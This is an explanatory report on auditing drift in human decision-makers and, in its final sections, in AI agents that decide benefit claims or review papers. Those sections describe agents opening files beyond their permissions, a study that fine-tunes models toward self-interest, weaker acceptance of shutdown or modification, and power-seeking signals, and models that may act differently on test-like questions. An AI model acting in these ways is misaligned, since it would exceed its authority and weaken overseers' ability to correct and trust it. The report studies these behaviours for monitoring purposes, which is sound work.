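1. The examiner chooses a type of loan, a period and two groups to compare, such as Black and white applicants.
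2. From the first group, the examiner picks applicants who were refused but came close to qualifying. From the second, the examiner picks applicants who only just qualified.
3. The examiner reads the files side by side and looks for refused applicants who were at least as well qualified as approved ones.
4. The lender explains the difference, and the examiner checks the explanation against the files.

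Suppose a lender limits debt payments to 43 percent of income. It approves a white applicant at 46 percent because the officer noted substantial savings, but refuses a Black applicant at 45 percent whose savings are just as large. A model might treat both decisions as noise near the limit. An examiner with both files can ask why the officer noted the savings only for the white applicant.

Examiners concentrate on borderline applicants because anyone would approve the strongest and refuse the weakest. A sample chosen this way is a poor basis for estimating how often a lender treats people differently. The FDIC manual also lets examiners review fewer files where a bank's own preventive measures cover the loans. This rewards banks that check themselves, but it also reduces outside checks on banks whose own audits appear sound.

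The method compares two groups of applicants, but a small change would let it detect drift. An auditor could match an officer's borderline refusals this year with her borderline approvals last year. If the rules are the same and she now refuses people who are better qualified than some she approved last year, she has probably become stricter.

### The current US rules on fair lending

Comparative file review tests for disparate treatment, in which a lender treats similar people differently because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. Regulators also used to look for disparate impact, where a policy that is the same for everyone puts one group at a disadvantage without a good business reason, but they have largely stopped doing so under federal credit law. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, told its examiners to stop in its July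 2025 bulletin *Fair Lending*. The OCC still analyses mortgage data for signs of disparate treatment, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025).

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) then issued a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which removes disparate impact from the regulation that implements the main federal law against credit discrimination. The rule took effect on July 21, 2026. The Bureau had already told Congress that it was focusing on direct evidence of intentional discrimination, as Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) describes.

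Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The plaintiffs in the first did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and Consumer Finance Monitor reports that written arguments will continue until January 12, 2027. Rouzer (2026) announced the second on October 29, on behalf of the plaintiffs' lawyers, in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Disparate-impact claims also remained possible under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws as of spring 2026, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*. Mortgage lenders therefore still had reason to check for such effects.

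These changes make the disagreement over the month-end gap more important. A monthly volume target is the same for every officer and applicant, so if the target alone produces the gap, the problem is mainly disparate impact. If officers give white applicants more help, it is disparate treatment, which the law still forbids. Approval rates can't separate the two, but the files might show whether officers gave white applicants more help.

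### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Employers often let managers overrule a test score, much as banks let loan officers overrule a credit score. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2017) studied 15 firms that hired people for low-skilled service work, similar to data entry or call-centre jobs. The firms introduced an online test of skills, personality and job fit, which rated 48 percent of applicants green, 32 percent yellow and 20 percent red. Managers saw the ratings but could still hire whomever they preferred.

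Locations adopted the test at different times, which let the researchers compare hires made with and without it. Workers hired after a location adopted the test stayed about 25 percent longer. Longer stays matter to these firms because they pay for weeks of training, and half of the workers whose full length of stay was known left within 99 days.

The researchers then looked at 91,000 people hired by 445 managers after testing began. They counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant and left a green one unhired, or hired a red applicant and left a green or yellow one unhired. Some pools of applicants offer more chances for exceptions than others, so they divided the count by the largest number possible:

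*exception rate = exceptions made / most exceptions possible*

A manager has four jobs to fill from a pool of five green, three yellow and two red applicants, and hires three greens and one yellow. Two greens remain unhired, so the yellow hire counts as two exceptions. Hiring both reds and two yellows would produce the most exceptions. The two reds would each be hired ahead of five greens and one yellow, making 12 exceptions, and the two yellows would each be hired ahead of five greens, making 10. The manager's exception rate is therefore 2/22, or 9 percent. The average rate in the real data was 22 percent.

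Managers who made exceptions to the test more often hired people who left sooner. Among managers at the same location with similar applicant pools, those with an exception rate one standard deviation (about 10 percentage points) above average hired workers who stayed 6 to 7 percent less time. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test missed, their hires should have stayed longer.

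The data show who took a job but not who received an offer, so if green applicants turned a manager down, hiring a yellow one would wrongly count as an exception. Hoffman and colleagues repeated the analysis using only pools with at least as many greens as hires, where this should happen less often, and the result held. They also compared workers hired as exceptions with applicants from the same pool whom the manager passed over but hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 14 percent longer than reds hired first, and passed-over yellows about 12 percent longer. Greens passed over for yellows stayed only 4 percent longer than those yellows, a difference that could be due to chance.

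The researchers had output per hour for about a quarter of hires and found no sign that exceptions raised it, as they might have if managers were accepting shorter stays in return for better work. The estimates were imprecise but ruled out a large benefit. So these managers probably overruled the test too often, though this was not an experiment in which some managers lost the right to make exceptions.

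An employer can audit with the exception rate, but should be careful about judging individual managers by it. Six percent of a 99-day stay is about six days, which adds up over thousands of hires but doesn't show that any particular manager with a high rate chooses badly. The study also covers simple work that people do alone, and the managers didn't usually supervise the people they hired. Private knowledge seems to have helped more in the older study of life insurance salesmen, where managers outperformed a model of their own judgements.

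To detect drift, an employer would have to track each manager's exception rate over time, and a single pool is too small for this. The average manager in the study hired from 18 pools, so a before-and-after comparison would have only nine pools on each side.

### The four-fifths test on one recruiter

The best-known check on hiring records in the United States is the four-fifths test. For each group, an employer divides the number of people selected by the number who applied to get a selection rate. If one group's rate is below 80 percent of the highest group's, that counts as a sign of possible discrimination.

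*selection ratio = lower selection rate / higher selection rate*

Suppose a recruiter considers 20 men and 20 women and selects five men and three women. The selection rates are 25 and 15 percent, so the ratio is 0.60 and she fails the four-fifths rule. If she had selected one more woman, the women's rate would have been 20 percent and the ratio 0.80, and she would have passed.

Chance alone produces many failures at this sample size. If the recruiter gives every man and every woman a 20 percent chance, the ratio falls below 0.80 about 71 percent of the time. Women are behind in half of these cases, so an even-handed recruiter has a 36 percent chance of being flagged for disadvantaging women. A recruiter who gives women only half the men's chance, 10 percent against 20, has a 73 percent chance of being flagged. If one recruiter in ten behaves like that and the rest are even-handed, fewer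 than one in five of these flags will be correct.

With 2,000 men and 2,000 women, an even-handed employer would fail the test less than once in a thousand times. But the test can still miss a real difference in a group that large. Selection rates of 20 and 17 percent give a ratio of 0.85, which passes. Yet chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, only about 1.5 percent of the time. The test suits a large employer better than a single recruiter, but even a large employer should also calculate how likely the gap is by chance.

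The four-fifths test also does not adjust for case mix. If one recruiter fills engineering jobs and another fills sales jobs, their applicants may differ in qualifications as well as sex. The test does not measure change over time either. Employers that run it on named recruiters may be profiling them under data protection law.

### Rater drift in interviews and exams

Testing bodies call drift in people who give scores "rater drift". A scorer can become harsher or more lenient, which changes the average. A scorer can also start giving nearly everyone a middle score, such as 3 out of 5. This may not change the average, so the audit also has to check the spread of the scores.

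Exam scorers are fairly easy to check with anchor cases, because an essay stays the same. A testing body can also have a second person score a random sample. Interviewers are harder to check, because their questions and manner affect the answers, and no two interviewers meet the same applicant under the same conditions. To address this, an employer can record some interviews, with the applicants' permission, and have interviewers rescore the recordings later.

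Suppose an interviewer scores ten recordings in January and again in June, and the average score rises from 3.2 to 3.6. If the changes in individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.7, the standard error of the average change is 0.7/√10, or 0.22. The rise of 0.4 is less than two standard errors, so it could be noise. With 30 recordings, the standard error would be 0.13, and the same rise would be good evidence that the interviewer had become more lenient.

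The order of the recordings matters too. Simonsohn and Gino, cited by Chen and colleagues, studied business school admission interviews and found signs that interviewers treat each day's applicants as a separate set and react to the scores they have already given that day. If the June session begins with several weak applicants, the next applicant may get a higher score as a result. The employer should therefore shuffle the recordings for each interviewer.

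Automated scoring can extend these checks to every answer. A program learns from essays that experienced people have scored, then scores new ones. If one scorer's marks rise steadily above the program's while other scorers' marks don't, a supervisor can re-mark a sample of that scorer's essays. But the program also learns the original scorers' mistakes. If they gave long essays too many marks, the program may flag a scorer who has stopped doing so.

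Baseball offers a cleaner case, because a machine measures what the human judges. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire decides whether the pitch passed through an officially defined zone. A tracking system in every major league stadium locates the ball to within about a centimetre. Chen and colleagues compared its measurements with about 1.5 million calls by 127 umpires from 2008 to 2012. The umpires were right on 86.6 percent of pitches overall and 99 percent of obvious ones, but only 60 percent of those within an inch and a half of the edge of the zone.

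The comparison also revealed an error that the accuracy rate would have hidden. Umpires were 0.9 percentage points less likely to call a strike if their previous call had been a strike, even for pitches in the same place. The effect was ten to fifteen times larger on ambiguous pitches than on obvious ones. An audit that mixes easy and difficult decisions will understate this kind of error on the difficult ones, so anchor cases should include plenty of borderline decisions. Few employers have anything as objective as the tracking system, so several experts need to agree on the answers to those borderline cases.

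### Finding a pattern and improving decisions

None of these lending and hiring studies tested whether an audit improves decisions. Giacoletti and colleagues and Hoffman and colleagues found patterns in records, but neither team sent flags to the people concerned and measured what they did next. The Indian experiment randomly varied loan officers' pay, and it suggests that officers can avoid a bad habit when accuracy matters enough to them. A warning from a computer might not have the same effect, and memos from experienced lawyers to judges at the veterans' board had no measurable effect.

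A bank or employer could run the missing test itself. It would audit all its officers, send a reviewer the flags for a randomly chosen half, and keep the other half's flags sealed until the end. Both halves should decide the same anchor cases before and after. Approval rates would be a poor measure of success, because officers who know about the audit can bring their rates back into line without deciding any better. Suppose each half has 50 officers, each officer decides 50 cases, and about a quarter of decisions are wrong. If the officers' true error rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error of the difference between the two halves at the end would be about 1.6 points, which is small enough to detect a fall in errors from 25 to 20 percent.

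## What the law allows such an audit to do

An agency or bank in the European Union that wanted to run this trial would first have to work out whether its audit is a high-risk AI system. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, lists high-risk uses in an annex, including assessing who qualifies for public benefits, scoring people's creditworthiness, selecting job applicants, and monitoring or evaluating staff. High-risk systems are legal, but the organisations that build and use them have substantial duties.

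A drift audit will often count as staff monitoring, which covers systematic checks on the quality of people's work. Adding a human reviewer doesn't change this, because the Act classifies a system by its intended purpose. But the Act has an exemption that closely fits this kind of audit.

### The exemption for detecting deviations

Under Article 6(3), a provider (the organisation that develops a system or has it developed) can treat a listed system as not high-risk if it meets one of four conditions. Point (c) covers systems that detect "decision-making patterns or deviations from prior decision-making patterns" and are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.

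Recital 53 of the AI Act, part of the explanatory text that precedes the articles, gives the example of a teacher's grading. The audit software compares finished grades with the teacher's own past grading and flags any that don't fit the pattern. If essays of a certain standard have earned 13 or 14 out of 20 all year and one earns 8, someone can reread that essay.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which appeared on 19 May, set three limits on point (c):

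1. The official must have completed every step of the assessment before the software examines it.
2. The software may only compare the decision with earlier ones. It must not derive criteria from those decisions and use them to propose a new result.
3. A person must properly review the case before the software's output changes or influences the decision. The reviewer has to consider the evidence behind the original decision as well as the flag, and the software has to give information about the discrepancy.

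The requirement of a completed assessment rules out warnings while an officer is still deciding. If the Social Security Administration's Insight program were subject to EU law, the Appeals Council's use of it on issued decisions could meet this requirement, but the hearing offices' use of it on drafts probably could not.

The ban on proposing new results is hard to apply to an audit that adjusts for case mix, because the audit's model uses earlier decisions to predict new ones. Fitting such a model is probably acceptable, since the draft's definition of a pattern includes patterns that predict decisions. Reporting that an officer approved 92 claims when the model predicted 80 does not propose a result for any particular claim. But showing a reviewer that one approved claim had only a 12 percent predicted chance of approval comes close to proposing a refusal.

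Point (c) mentions only earlier patterns, so an audit against the written rule may fit better under point (b), which covers systems that improve the result of completed human work. The draft's examples of such systems include software that flags errors or contradictions in finished work.

The exemption also does not apply if the audit is part of a larger system that influences decisions. For example, if a flag on an approved claim automatically queues the claimant for reinvestigation, a regulator who followed the draft would probably treat the audit and the queue as one high-risk system.

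### When an audit becomes profiling

A system that profiles people can't use the exemption at all. The AI Act takes its definition of profiling from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law: automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as performance at work, reliability or behaviour. Two examples in the draft fall on opposite sides of this line:

| | Eligibility decisions | Recruitment |
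|---|---|---|
| What the software analyses | Officials' past eligibility checks | Recruiters' decisions and personal characteristics |
| When it runs | After the officials have finished | Before recruitment is complete |
| Purpose | Quality assurance and reporting | Finding inconsistencies and departures from company policy |
| Does it evaluate staff? | No | Yes |
| Result | Can be exempt | Profiling, so not exempt |

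The eligibility tool must not be used in staff appraisals or to propose outcomes on live cases. The recruitment tool loses the exemption because it evaluates the recruiters, even though the European Commission accepts that the tool could otherwise fall under point (c).

This creates a problem for drift audits, because drift is a change in how a particular decision-maker decides. An audit can report that an office approves more back-pain claims on weak evidence than it did last year, which is a finding about decisions. But if it reports that Officer B approved 12 more claims than her cases would predict, that is a finding about her work, and her manager will probably want to know it for that reason.

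An agency could remove the officers' identities and audit whole offices. This would be good at finding drift that all the officers share, but it would miss most individual drift. Suppose an office has 20 officers, each of whom decides 200 claims a month and normally approves 40 percent. If one officer's rate rises by 6 percentage points, the office's rate rises by only 0.3 points. The standard error for 4,000 claims is about 0.8 points, so the change would be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. A CUSUM of that officer's own decisions would typically detect the same change in about five months. If all 20 officers drifted by 6 points together, the office's rate would move by almost eight standard errors in the first month.

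Neither example settles the case in between, where software tracks each officer's decisions but ignores her age, background and other characteristics. The recital's teacher example suggests that comparing one person with her own past can be exempt. One way to reconcile it with the ban on profiling is to ask whether a flag is used to correct a grade or to evaluate the teacher. On that reading, a list of unusual decisions for review could be exempt, but a monthly chart of a named officer's approvals, sent to her manager, would probably be profiling. The draft also requires the exemptions to be read narrowly, which makes the chart harder to defend. Replacing her name with a code wouldn't help much if the agency could still look up who she was.

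The draft leaves two other ways to avoid the staff-monitoring category. Software that supports staff and reports only to the worker concerned generally falls outside it, if it isn't designed to press people for more output. An officer could therefore receive her own drift chart, much as the Social Security Administration's judges can look up their own figures, but nobody else would know if she ignored it. Employers can also use software solely to meet an external legal duty, so a bank might audit its lending for discrimination if the law required it to, but it would have to keep the results out of performance reviews.

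An AI agent is not a natural person, so evaluating one isn't profiling. But point (c) refers to a completed *human* assessment, so it is unclear whether an audit of an agent's decisions would qualify for the exemption.

### Duties and dates

Before an exempt system goes into use, its provider must still record why the system would otherwise be high-risk, which condition for exemption it meets and why it doesn't profile anyone. The provider must also register the system in an EU database. No authority has to approve the exemption in advance, but regulators can examine it later and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

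The duties for a high-risk audit are much heavier. According to the law blog Data Protection Report (2026), the provider has to manage the system's risks throughout development, write detailed technical documentation, complete a conformity assessment and register the system. The organisation that uses it must assign competent people to oversee it and inform those affected. An employer must also tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. An agency that builds its own audit has both sets of duties. A company might also have both if its personnel department uses a general-purpose chatbot to rate recruiters for drift, because that use can make the company the provider of a high-risk system even if it never meant to build one.

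Public bodies and some private users must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before they start. The European Commission is consulting on a template for this assessment until 15 January 2027, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

The high-risk rules for these uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. The rules will cover systems already in use by then only if their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A benefits agency that launches an audit system before December 2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before the high-risk duties apply.

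The final guidelines, which may change the examples, are due by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), but they don't seem to have appeared by early December. The general part of the package, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so even the final guidelines won't bind anyone.

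### Limits on auditing judges

American federal law has no equivalent of Article 6(3)(c). The limits that matter most for a drift audit protect judges, including those who decide benefit appeals inside agencies. Under Social Security regulations, the Appeals Council can select decisions for corrective review at random or because they have features that make errors likely, but not because of which judge or office made them. It may select approvals that rest on a single medical report, for example, but not the approvals of one judge whose rate has risen. The focused reviews described earlier avoid this restriction because they do not change the outcomes.

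The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that advises other agencies on procedure, took a similar position in Recommendation 2013-1. It supported using statistics and other neutral criteria to choose decisions for review, but advised against using these reviews to evaluate or discipline judges.

In the early 1980s the Social Security Administration singled out judges who approved many claims and reviewed more of their decisions. The judges' association sued, and in *Association of Administrative Law Judges v. Heckler* (1984) a federal court found that the focus on approval rates could have undermined the judges' independence. The court issued no order, because the agency had already begun to change the programme.

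The European and American rules therefore restrict different things. The EU exemption depends on whether the software evaluates a person, and that limit applies to everyone, including junior benefits officers. The Social Security regulation restricts how the Council picks cases to correct and doesn't protect loan officers or recruiters.

France goes further than either for its judges. A March 2019 law bans reusing the identities of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices, with a maximum penalty of five years in prison. The ban accompanied a plan to publish court rulings online, and France's Constitutional Council upheld it, reasoning that profiling could expose judges to pressure and help litigants shop for a favourable court. A study like that of the Harris County magistrates would probably be illegal if it used published French rulings.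 The ban is less clearly aimed at court managers who study their own internal records, and it doesn't cover benefits officers.

### Independence and consistency

These limits are meant to protect decisional independence, the principle that a judge should decide each case on its evidence and the law, without pressure over the result. A judge who knows that a high approval rate brings extra scrutiny has a reason to refuse a borderline claim regardless of the evidence. The danger is greater when the agency that runs the audit also pays the benefits, because it may prefer to investigate generous judges rather than strict ones. Goldberg's results for psychologists also suggest that an unusual judge is not necessarily a bad one.

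The reply is that judges' independence exists for the sake of claimants, who are also owed consistency. GAO's estimates suggest that similar claimants can win or lose depending on the judge, and someone who loses for that reason doesn't benefit from the judge's independence. Independence also doesn't entitle a judge to skip a question that the regulations require, and an audit can find such omissions without pressing the judge to reach a particular result.

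Judges' independence is therefore a good reason not to reward or punish them for their approval rates, but it gives little reason not to study those rates. An agency can use the rates to decide which kinds of case to examine, then base any correction on legal errors that a reviewer finds in the files. The Board of Veterans' Appeals went too far when it cited independence to reject even a study of how to evaluate its judges' consistency, because such a study need not change any decision or affect anyone's career.

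Most benefits officers, loan officers and recruiters have no comparable independence, because their managers can already tell them how to apply the rules. Their stronger objection is that a statistical flag may be wrong and still damage their careers. The false-alarm rates worked out earlier make this a serious objection to using flags directly in appraisals, but not to using them to choose which files to read.

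## Applying the same audit to AI agents

An AI agent has no career that a mistaken flag could damage, and an agency can test it in ways no benefits officer would put up with, such as having it decide the same 500 claims every night. As long as each run starts afresh, with no stored notes from earlier runs, the agent can't recognise a claim from the night before.

Agents can depart from a standard in two ways, which need different checks. First, the model or its settings may change, so that the agent decides similar claims differently from last month. This drift between versions closely resembles a change in an officer's habits. Second, an agent may overstep its instructions partway through a task, for example by opening files it has no permission to use. Researchers also call this drift, although the agent may have behaved the same way last month.

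### What carries over from the audit of people

All six steps of the audit still apply, but the record needs more detail. A name and a date usually show which officer made a decision, but for an agent, the agency needs to record the exact version of the model, its instructions, tools and settings, and any notes it has stored, because a change in any of these can change a decision. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had language models from several companies decide whether to invest in start-ups, and repeated the test a year later. In the first round, the software did not save the model name that each company's server returned, so Facchini later had to use program code and billing records to establish which models had answered.

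An agent's past version is an even better reference standard than an officer's past decisions, because the agency can rerun it. If the old version is still available, the agency can give it this month's claims and compare its decisions with the new version's on the same claims. This removes case mix from the comparison without statistical adjustment. But the old version may not be available for long. Of the four models that Facchini tested in September 2025, only one was still available under the same name and by the same route a year later. The companies promised between zero and six months' notice of such changes. An agency should therefore save the old version's decisions on a large set of anchor cases before that version is withdrawn.

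Other agents are a poor standard for judging an AI agent, because copies of one model share its errors. If an agency runs 20 copies and all of them accept weak evidence of back injuries, none will look unusual beside the others. Using models from different companies only partly solves this, because they can share preferences too. In all 16 of Facchini's test runs, which covered models from five companies, the models gave more money to founders from elite universities. Averaging the models' decisions would leave a shared preference like this in place.

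The written rule works at least as well for agents as for officers. The agency can also rerun a claim through an agent with one fact changed, which it can't do with an officer who has already read the file. For example, if the income limit is $1,500 a month, the agency can raise a claimant's recorded income from $1,490 to $1,510 and check that the decision changes.

Later outcomes are still slow to arrive and missing for refused applicants. A language model's training data may also include the outcome. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, tested AI models that review scientific papers. Given only the titles of papers that a conference had already decided on, Claude Opus 5.5 named the first author in 27 cases, all correctly. An older version, Opus 4.6, accepted all 11 decided papers that it reported recognising, when about five acceptances would have been expected. Anchor cases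 should therefore come from unpublished files, which are easier to find for benefit claims than for court rulings.

Officers tend to change one at a time, but an update can change every decision an agent makes overnight. The 1,000 officers in the earlier example decide 200,000 claims a month. If one model decided all those claims and its approval rate fell by 3.8 percentage points, it would refuse 7,600 more claims every month. The agency should therefore run the anchor cases before each update goes live instead of waiting for the end of the quarter.

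The agency can also use a more sensitive test. A limit of two standard errors produced 45 false flags a month with 1,000 officers, but it gives only about one false flag in every 22 updates when a single model is tested once per update. If a reviewer confirms that something is wrong, the agency can keep the old version or rewrite the agent's instructions, then run the anchor cases again to check the fix.

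### The same 500 claims before and after an update

Suppose the agency has 500 anchor cases. The old version of its agent approved 260 of them, or 52 percent. After an update, the agent approves 241, or 48.2 percent. Here is how the individual decisions compare:

| | New version approves | New version refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Old version approves | 233 | 27 |
| Old version refuses | 8 | 232 |

So 35 decisions differ, 27 of them towards refusal and 8 towards approval. An analyst who treated the two approval rates as separate samples would calculate:

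*SE = √(0.52 × 0.48 / 500 + 0.482 × 0.518 / 500) = 0.0316*

*z = (0.52 − 0.482) / 0.0316 = 1.2*

Chance would produce a gap at least this large about 23 percent of the time, so the analyst would probably dismiss it.

This calculation allows for the possibility that one batch of claims was stronger than the other. That can't have happened here, because both versions decided the same claims. A paired test removes this source of uncertainty by using only the decisions that changed:

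1. Count the changes in each direction, which gives 27 and 8.
2. Assume that the update made the agent neither stricter nor more lenient. Each change is then equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss.
3. Calculate how far apart the two counts would typically be by chance. For 35 tosses, this is √35, or 5.92.
4. Divide the actual difference by that figure.

*z = (27 − 8) / √(27 + 8) = 19 / 5.92 = 3.2*

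Thirty-five coin tosses would split at least this unevenly only about 0.2 percent of the time. If the coin-toss assumption holds, the same 500 claims that looked inconclusive now give strong evidence of a shift towards refusal.

### How often an agent disagrees with itself

The agency can check that assumption only by running the old version more than once, because language models can give different answers to the same question. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites a study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou in which versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave different answers when rerun 2.8 and 7.0 percent of the time, respectively. At 7 percent, rerunning an unchanged agent would change about 35 of its 500 decisions.

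The number of changed decisions is therefore hard to interpret on its own. Suppose the agency runs the old version twice and 33 decisions differ, 17 towards refusal and 16 towards approval. Then 35 changes after the update would not be unusual, and only the lopsided split suggests drift. But if the old version changes only five decisions between runs, 35 changes would be a sign of real change even if they split about evenly, because opposite changes can cancel out in the total number of approvals.

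A whole run can also shift toward approval or denial even when the version is the same. Kaplan found that the same model's results differed by up to about 3 percentage points between servers. On 500 claims, 3 points is 15 decisions, which is most of the net shift of 19 in the example. The paired test doesn't account for this because it assumes that chance affects each claim independently. The agency should run the old version several times, on different days and servers, and see how much its total approvals vary. If they regularly vary by 15, a shift of 19 is weak evidence that the update had an effect.

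Some tasks produce less disagreement. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had AI models decide what remedy customers should get for complaints about financial companies. When the same model decided complaints again, 97.2 percent of the decisions were identical, and Priest detected no drift. At that rate, the decision would change in about 14 of 500 anchor cases.

Rewording a case can also change the decision. Priest had two language models rewrite each complaint in different styles and told them to keep the facts. Two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about a payment between 2.6 and 6.3 percent of the time. Some rewrites did alter the facts, but the disagreement persisted among those that two AI checkers had passed. An agency should therefore use exactly the same text for its anchor cases in every test, or it would mistake some of this variation for drift.

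### Calibrating the test

Before scientists trust a laboratory scale, they check that it gives the same reading twice and that it weighs a known mass correctly. Kaplan applied the same idea to drift in language models' "dispositions", meaning their stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests.

Kaplan used two small open models. Qwen3.5-9B can reason in writing before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct does not. One set of 30 questions tested self-interest, for example whether the model turns down access or resources that its task doesn't need. Another 30 tested whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each of these questions came in six wordings. A third set had 35 harmful requests that the model should refuse. A separate language model labelled every answer as aligned or not, where "aligned" meant the answer the test's author considered right.

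The first test was a null test, in which each version of a model answered every question twice, so the true difference between the two sets of answers was zero. On self-interest, the measured differences were typically about 3 percentage points. The 95 percent interval wrongly excluded zero in 2 of 40 comparisons, as expected by chance. Most of the noise came from randomness in the models' answers, and only 2 to 16 percent came from the labelling model. Adding questions would therefore improve the test more than using a better labeller.

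Kaplan then created drift of known strength by fine-tuning finished models, which means training them further, on 6,000 medical questions with answers. In some training sets every answer was correct, and in others a fixed share was subtly harmful. Kaplan compared each resulting model with the one trained only on correct answers, because even harmless fine-tuning can change behaviour. For example, Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points after training on correct advice.

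The instrument's precision is the smallest change it would detect 80 percent of the time:

*smallest detectable change = 2.8 × SE*

For self-interest, the smallest shift that could be reliably detected was about 3 points when Qwen reasoned before answering. It was roughly 6.5 to 11 points for Llama and for Qwen without reasoning, whose answers varied more. In the benefits example, the standard error of the paired difference is √35/500, or 1.2 points, so 500 anchor cases are enough to reliably detect a shift of about 3.3 points. Detecting a shift half that size would take 2,000 cases.

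The self-interest results were:

| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, with reasoning | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, without reasoning | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | – | – | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

When Qwen reasoned first, the share of its answers that were aligned did not detectably change until nine-tenths of the training answers were harmful. With reasoning switched off, that share had changed by 30 percentage points in the same fine-tuned model when three-quarters of the training answers were harmful. At that same proportion of harmful training answers, 2 percent of Qwen's answers to new medical questions were harmful with reasoning and 42 percent without it.

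Measurements inside the model also indicated that the training had changed it. When 75 percent of the training answers were harmful, an internal signal associated with seeking power had moved 71 percent of the way to its value in the model trained only on harmful answers. But the signal wasn't specific to harm, because training on correct advice had already moved it about twice as far as the harmful answers then did. An auditor who doesn't compare the model with one trained on harmless answers could mistake an ordinary update for a dangerous one.

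In a separate run, letting the model reason for 256 tokens (word fragments) before answering reduced the shift in its answers at the 75 percent share from 21 points to 5. Less than 2 percent of replies had harmful reasoning followed by an aligned answer, so the model doesn't seem to have been planning harm and then hiding it. One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers directly. Another is that reasoning lets the model's original safety training take effect again. Kaplan's experiments don't establish whether either explanation is correct.

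The study used small models and drift that Kaplan induced on purpose. It did not test suppliers' updates, and most of its questions look like test questions, which models trained to satisfy a grader might treat differently from real work. The figures therefore don't predict how much a commercial agent will drift, but the method is easy to reuse.

A benefits agency could run its unchanged agent twice, then introduce a change of known size in a test copy. For example, the agency could instruct the copy to demand a second medical report for one in four back-injury claims, then check that the audit detects the change. The agency should also treat the amount of reasoning the agent does as part of its version, because decisions could change if managers shorten the reasoning to save money, even if the supplier hasn't changed the model.

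The agency should also report results by type of claim. In a preliminary run across seven dispositions, Kaplan's overall score fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but the score for self-interest fell by about 18 points.

### Version changes in models that judge cases

No published study appears to have run the full human-audit design, from anchor cases to flags and human review, on agents that decide benefits, credit or hiring cases. The closest is Facchini's study of venture investment, which gave the same cases to the same model over 13 months. In each run, a model received the same pitch 5,400 times, with founders who differed in name and university. The runs took place in September 2025, in September 2026 and five weeks after that.

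OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was the only model still available under its original name. In 2025 it gave graduates of elite universities about €17,000 more than other founders on average, and a year later about €13,000 more. The gap hardly changed over the next five weeks, which suggests that the yearly change was more than ordinary variation. A joint test of nine effects, including gender and origin, also found a change (p = 0.005). But no single effect passed the strictest test, so it isn't certain which of the model's preferences had changed. Facchini also couldn't tell whether OpenAI had altered how it ran the model or replaced it with another model under the same name.

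A replacement model can show an old bias in a new form. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded elite graduates 7 percentage points more often than others, and its successor did so 33 points more often. But among founders who received money, elite graduates got about €30,000 more than others from the first model and €9,000 more from its successor, so an audit that tracked only the amounts would have recorded an improvement.

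One repeat run may also be too few to measure ordinary variation. With the same settings, the preference for elite graduates in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in five weeks. If a model's preference can change that much in five weeks, a difference between two yearly tests doesn't show a steady trend.

Guo's study of paper reviews comes closer to the paired test. It covered submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, before the conference had decided on them. On 183 randomly chosen submissions, the share rated acceptable fell by 52 percentage points from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5. On 60 submissions, it fell by 53 points between two versions of Google's Gemini. No paper moved from rejection to acceptance in either comparison.

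A change this large can be detected with fewer than 500 anchor cases. In a set of 22 papers, 15 moved from acceptance to rejection between the two Opus versions and none moved the other way, so *z = 15 / √15 = 3.9*. Guo also measured how often each version disagreed with itself. When each Opus version reviewed the 22 papers again, only one paper changed sides. Three papers changed sides for one Gemini version and five for the other.

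The newer Opus version still ranked papers in much the same order as the older one, with a correlation of 0.73 across 57 papers, although their acceptance rates differed by 44 percentage points. This resembles an officer who still recognizes the stronger claims but now applies a stricter standard. Telling the models that the conference accepts about 30 percent of papers did not close the gap, as Opus 4.6 then accepted 92 percent of the small set and Opus 5.5 accepted 12 percent.

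The older version was not a sound standard either. On the small set, human reviewers rated papers acceptable 31 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for Opus 4.6 and 12 percent for Opus 5.5. An audit against the agent's own past would show that the new version was much stricter, but not that both versions were far from the human reviewers. An agency therefore also needs anchor cases, with answers that people have agreed on.

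Guo also looked for the stage at which the change arose, which an auditor can't easily do with a person. Guo removed the scores from each version's written critiques and had both versions rate the critiques alone. Averaged across the two raters, the acceptance rate was 35 points lower for Opus 5.5's critiques than for Opus 4.6's. Much of the change therefore came from what the newer version wrote about a paper, before it chose a score. An agency could run the same test on an agent that summarises the medical evidence and then decides the claim. If the new summaries lead even the old version to refuse more claims, the reviewer should start with the summaries.

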